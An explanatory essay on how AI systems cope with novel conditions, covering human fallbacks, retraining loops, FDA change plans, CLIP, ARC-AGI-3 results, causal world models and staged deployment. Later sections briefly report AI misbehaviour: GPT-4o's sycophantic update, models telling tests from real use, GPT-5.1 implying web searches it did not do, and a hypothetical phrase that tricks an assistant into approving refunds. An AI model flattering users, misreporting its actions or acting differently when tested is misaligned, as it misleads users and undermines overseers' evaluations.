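Many designs rely on a person as the last resort, but that person is often poorly placed to help. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the easy work and leaves people with the cases that designers could not automate, while depriving them of the practice they need to handle those cases well.

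People also need time to take over. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. At 108 km/h, a car covers 57 metres in the shorter time and 771 metres in the longer one. A driver who has taken the wheel may still need more time to understand the situation.

False alarms make this worse, because people learn to ignore a warning that is nearly always wrong. Only 12% of the patients flagged by the first version of Epic's sepsis model had sepsis, yet the model was still about 60 times as precise as the robot's novelty alarm. A handover works better if the system can first reach a safe state on its own. A robot that has already stopped can wait a minute for a remote worker, whereas a car on a motorway needs a response at once.

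### Finding, collecting and retraining

A fallback deals with a new scooter once, but the robot will meet the same scooter again tomorrow. This is why the National Academies want engineers to keep collecting data and retraining after deployment, a process they call the "outer loop". It also includes changing the planning software if the new object needs different treatment. (A model that recognises scooters is little use if the planner expects them to move like prams.)

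If three new kinds of object appear each month and the loop takes four months to deal with each, about 12 kinds will be unresolved on the streets at any moment. Until a kind is resolved, safety depends on the fallback or on keeping the robots away. The company can reduce the number of unresolved kinds by working faster. Dietterich recommends keeping the whole design process on standby so that engineers can resume it as soon as something changes, an idea he takes from the safety researcher David Woods.

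If the company collects only images that triggered an alarm, it will never collect the novelties that the detector missed. It should also label a random sample of the images that triggered no alarm. This sample must be large when novelties are rare. If one in 10,000 of these images is novel, the company must label about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A retrained model may get scenes wrong that the old one handled well, so engineers should test it on old cases as well as new ones. Its features will also have changed, so they need to reset the thresholds of any detector built on those features. If the alarm came from a faulty camera, they should repair the camera instead of retraining, since training on its images would adapt the model to the fault.

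Near misses can reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. Dietterich proposes treating anomalies and near misses as early signs of unknown ways to fail. If near misses are 100 times as common as collisions and the two rise together, an operator who tracks near misses will detect a doubling of the danger about 100 times sooner than one who tracks only collisions.

Some near misses, such as hard braking or passing too close to an obstacle, are easy to record, but others leave no trace in the usual logs. Dietterich describes a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, so the car's records show that it kept its distance. To find such cases, engineers have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking. Dietterich notes that a mathematical theory of causation exists for this but that AI methods for applying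 it are still needed.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Regulation can slow the outer loop. In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually has to submit a change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A model that needs retraining every few months would be waiting for review much of the time. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make changes without a new submission, as long as they follow the plan.

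The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans to make. A modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The changes should keep the device within its intended use.

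Suppose a company sells a model that detects pneumonia in adults' chest X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new X-ray machines, require a minimum number of images from several hospitals, and state that the company will keep the old version if the new one misses more cases. The company could not use the plan to start selling the model for children or for a different disease.

Such a plan sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, so a disappointing result is harder to explain away. It still needs fresh test data, because repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. If a company tries 20 retrained versions that are no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

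The plan also works only for changes that the maker can describe in advance, such as a new scanner. For a new disease that the plan didn't list, the maker would normally need a new submission. Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that anyone will notice when a change is needed. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response.

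## Do general-purpose models trained on very broad data avoid the problem?

The FDA's change plans work because each medical device has a declared use, so its maker can list likely changes in advance. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose language model, because people use it for tax questions, software, homework and almost anything else. Companies train models such as GPT and Claude on much of the public web, along with books and computer code. Kerbs, snow, guide dogs and flooded underpasses all appear somewhere in that data, although nobody set out to collect examples of them.

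Broad data should help in two ways. It covers more kinds of input, so the model has to guess less often about inputs unlike those it was trained on. It also makes misleading cues less useful. In one warehouse, a safety vest may be an excellent sign that the robot should wait, but it is a poor sign across pictures from thousands of places, so a model trained on all of them is less likely to rely on it.

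### What made CLIP robust

The first strong evidence came from image models. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. ImageNetV2 is a set of test photographs collected in an attempt to repeat the procedure behind the original ImageNet test. People do about equally well on both sets. Most models trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original, while CLIP scored only 6 points lower.

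A model that does better on the old test usually does better on the new one too, so researchers first subtract that effect. They fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on the new test from its accuracy on the old one. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above the curve:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

If ordinary models that score 75% on the old test score 63% on the new one, and CLIP scores 75% on the old test and 69% on the new one, CLIP's effective robustness is 6 points.

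CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of training data, its variety, the captions used in training, the text used when classifying, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The network trained with captions was no more robust than the one trained with labels.

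Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of CLIP's training images explained nearly all of the gain. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting OpenAI use unlabelled images. The amount of data was not the cause, since earlier work had shown that removing training images at random lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. For the robot, this suggests that another million images from the same warehouse would improve its accuracy there but not its ability to cope with a street.

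The best network trained on the recovered captions got only 31.5% of ImageNet images right, so applying the experiment's result to CLIP assumes that the pattern holds for much more accurate models. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. Even if variety was the cause, it only halved the loss of accuracy.

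### Games that nobody has seen before

Testing a language model on something unfamiliar is hard when its training data include most of the web. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tried to solve this by hiring developers to invent new games. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to find out what the few available actions do by trying them. The developers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They also checked whether one short program could solve two games at once, which would have meant the games were too alike.

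Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed it on first meeting. Official scores come from private games, which the developers made deliberately different from the public examples. The score for a level depends on how many actions the model takes, $a$, compared with a fairly good human player, $h$:

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

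A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1% for that level. (A cap limits the credit for beating the person, and later levels count for more.)

When the test came out in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Scores rose very quickly after that.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
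| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The later figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, but Faisal gives 81.2%.

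In March, *ARC-AGI-3* described the newest models as limited in novel domains. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody can sample a changing world is weaker against a system that can work out the rules of a new game while playing it.

The standard set-up lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep between moves, while the adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6. A score therefore measures a model together with the software around it, and a company that deploys the same model with different software can't assume the same performance. But the set-up doesn't explain most of the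 progress, since scores on the standard one rose from under 1% to about 80%.

Some of this ability comes from learning during use. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on a smaller open model without training its weights on the test games. The agent tries a few actions, checks a guess about the rules, and records confirmed and rejected rules in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Such an agent carries out a small version of the outer loop described for the robot, within a single game and without retraining.

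It is less clear how much breadth contributes. Faisal reports that a tiny model trained from scratch, without the broad data behind a large language model, scored 35.69% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Hand-written guidance can also raise a score without making a model more adaptable. In the foundation's early trials, researchers built general-purpose software around Claude Opus 4.6 while looking at only three games. The software raised the score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one unseen game, but on another the score stayed at 0%.

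Training on very broad data can also make a model familiar with a test that was meant to be new to it. When the foundation checked Gemini 3 on earlier ARC puzzles, it gave the model grids of bare numbers. The model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC normally assigns to those numbers, although the instructions had not mentioned them. The foundation inferred that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. A company could train a model on millions of invented puzzles of the same type until few real ones were new to it. That is a legitimate way to get better at puzzles, but a high score would then be weaker evidence that the model can handle other kinds of unfamiliar situations.

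Even completely new games are an easy kind of open world. Nothing moves until the player acts, every game has a solution that some people found on their first attempt, and the game shows clearly when a level is over. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but considered how robust its ability is to be the key unanswered question. Marcus expected many problems with open-ended real tasks, where answers are harder to check.

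### Does adapting to change require a causal model?

GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as compact logical rules and used them to plan. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had given a mathematical reason to expect something like this from any system that copes with enough kinds of change.

A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it contains more information than frequencies alone. For example, people carry umbrellas and pavements are slippery on rainy days, so if the robot can see umbrellas but can't judge the surface, it should slow down when it sees them. If a shop gives away umbrellas on a dry day, the robot should ignore them, but nobody could work that out from the old data without knowing that umbrellas don't make pavements slippery.

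Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some variables and makes a decision, which earns it a utility $U$. A shift is an intervention that changes a variable by a fixed rule, for instance by forcing it to take one value, or a random mixture of such changes. The agent's regret is the amount of expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

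They prove that if an agent has zero regret under all these shifts, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility. This holds for almost all environments, and the only exceptions are finely balanced ones.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for waiting when someone is in its path or driving when nobody is, and 0 otherwise. It can't see the path, and an observer doesn't know the probability $p$ that someone is there. The observer tells the robot that an experimenter will put a person in the path with probability $q$ and otherwise leave things alone. The chance of a person is now $q+(1-q)p$, and the robot should wait once that exceeds one half. If the observer raises $q$ gradually and the robot switches from driving to waiting at $q=0.375$, then

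$$p=\frac{0.5-0.375}{1-0.375}=0.2$$

From the robot's decisions alone, the observer has learned how often people stand in the path. With more variables and more interventions, the same approach also shows which variables cause which others.

If the agent is imperfect, the reconstruction is approximate. With a regret of up to 0.02, the robot could switch anywhere between $q=0.3625$ and $q=0.3875$, so the observer would put $p$ between about 18% and 22%. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find good decisions under such shifts.

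These results rest on the strong assumption that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it can't see. No real system has passed such a test, and the ARC games cover only a tiny part of it. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model. They also assume that the agent is told what has changed, which strengthens the conclusion because the agent needs a causal model even with that information.

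The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to agents whose actions affect their environment. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), deals with agents that pursue goals over several steps. It notes that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning how its environment changes.

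The theorem does not cover changes in the set of variables, and this is its most important exclusion for an open world. An intervention changes the value of a variable already in the model, such as how many people carry umbrellas, whereas a new kind of delivery machine adds a variable the model lacks. An agent could therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem and still have no information about the new machine.

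The theorem shows that perfect adaptation requires a causal model, not that broad training produces one. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model if the training data fit several equally well. Broad data are less likely to have this problem, because they include many environments and descriptions of what happened when people changed things. But good performance on most inputs doesn't show that a model has learned the right causes. For example, KataGo played superbly in almost every position but still misjudged rings of stones.

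### What breadth leaves unsolved

Suppose the robot company uses a language model to answer customers' messages. The company no longer needs to collect examples of every question, but it still has to find out how well the model will answer them.

Dietterich points out that general-purpose AI has no defined operational design domain outside narrow applications. Without one, engineers can't check whether the training data covers the intended conditions or specify when a fallback should begin. Dietterich adds that the technology changes often, which alters what the systems can do and what harm they can cause. The range of uses grows partly because the models improve. People who find that a model writes short programs well will soon ask it for long ones.

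Nobody knows how often each of those future uses will come up. A low average error on a test therefore doesn't predict the error in use, just as the robot's warehouse score didn't predict its errors where rare scenes were common. A broader test would include more subjects, but someone would still have to choose how much weight to give each one.

A model's knowledge also stops at the date of its last training data. If the town later bans delivery robots from a street, that is a concept shift, and training on more text from before the ban cannot correct it. A search tool helps if the model searches when it should and finds the current rule.

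Agents add another difficulty, because their own actions determine what they encounter next. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose an agent learns from recordings of an expert and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it stays in situations like the expert's. One mistake can take it into a situation that the expert never got into, where in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is then at most about

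$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, that is about 5 mistakes. An agent that recovered immediately after each mistake would average 0.1. Both agents would have the same error rate when tested on the expert's recordings.

Letting the agent practise helps, because it learns from the situations that its own mistakes create. Developers now train agents extensively by trial and error, and the best agents often notice and correct their mistakes. The ARC games reward this skill. But most of the games can be restarted, and many have an undo button, whereas an agent that has emailed a customer's address to a stranger can't undo it.

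### Good test results and disappointing use

A medical experiment shows how far a language model's test results can differ from its results with people. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name a relevant condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

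| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choosing what to do | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People given a language model did no better than the control group. They often left out important details, and they didn't always adopt a correct suggestion when the model made one. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients, but the results did not predict the failures with real people. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out written cases and were not real patients. Even so, a gap of 60 percentage points is too large for a company to ignore when it has only the results in the first column.

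Programming tests can mislead in a similar way. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the evaluation group METR tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use as written, because it lacked tests or documentation or fell short of the projects' standards. The sample is small and the model is old, but the same problem can affect any score that counts only what a program can check.

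More recent evidence is mostly informal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the model that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and reports that most feedback was negative. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports user complaints. People who post about a new model are not a random sample of its users, so these reports can't establish how often it fails. But they identify an ability that ARC-AGI-3's games hardly test, because a game has one right goal and a customer's message may have several plausible ones.

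Recent system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks, also report that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

### Building a smaller world around a general model

Developers respond by restoring some of the limits that a general model lacks, most simply by selling a narrow product. The robot company can restrict its assistant to deliveries, refunds and opening hours, and hand everything else to staff. It can then list the scenarios, test each one and compare the tests with customers' actual messages. Dietterich excludes narrow applications like this one from his point about missing operating domains.

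Customers will still write about other things, so the system needs a way to recognise messages outside its limits. A broad model helps because it can usually interpret an unexpected message, even one it isn't supposed to handle. Training the model further on a narrow task may weaken that advantage. Fang and colleagues cite a study of image models in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during such training.

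Limits on tools and permissions restrict the system's actions rather than its inputs, so, unlike an operating domain, they also apply to messages that nobody anticipated. Suppose the assistant can issue refunds of at most £20 each and £1,000 a day in total. If someone discovers a phrase that makes it approve every claim, the company loses at most £1,000 that day. Ordinary software can enforce both limits, so they don't depend on the model detecting the trick.

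A company can similarly let an agent read files but not delete them, give it a copy of a database to work on, or require a person's approval before it makes a payment. These controls make the agent less useful, which creates pressure to relax them. Approval also becomes a weak safeguard if staff see hundreds of harmless requests a day and stop reading them. Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customers' addresses and send messages to anyone can leak the addresses.

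Staged release limits how many people a failure can affect. If the company first gives the assistant to 1% of its customers and sees no serious mistakes in 3,000 independent conversations, it can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of serious mistakes is below 1 in 1,000 for customers like those. Choosing the 1% at random matters because volunteers tend to be more interested in technology and more forgiving than other customers.

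Releasing a model to a few users first only helps if someone measures the right thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for flattery. Users' approval was a poor measure of flattery because people often like being flattered.

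Samples of real use can make tests more realistic. OpenAI described one method in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). Researchers take past conversations with identifying details removed, replace the old model's last reply with one from the new model, and check the new replies for problems. Because the conversations come from actual users, they look like real use, and the mix of questions doesn't depend on a test designer's list. Using this method, the researchers found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for information.

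A random sample of last month's conversations is statistically representative of last month's use. It is a much better basis for predicting next month's error rate than a collection of exam questions, and the company can monitor for drift to learn when the sample has become outdated. But detecting rare failures still requires very large samples.

Replaying also becomes less accurate as conversations and tasks get longer. The old conversation contains the customer's response to the old model, so it doesn't show how the customer would have answered the new one. The problem is worse for agents, because a different first action leads to different files, web pages and error messages that aren't in the old record. Testers have to simulate them, and the simulation may differ from the real world in ways that matter. Old records also don't cover new uses. If the company lets its assistant rebook deliveries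 for the first time, no past conversation will show how it behaves when two customers want the last free slot.
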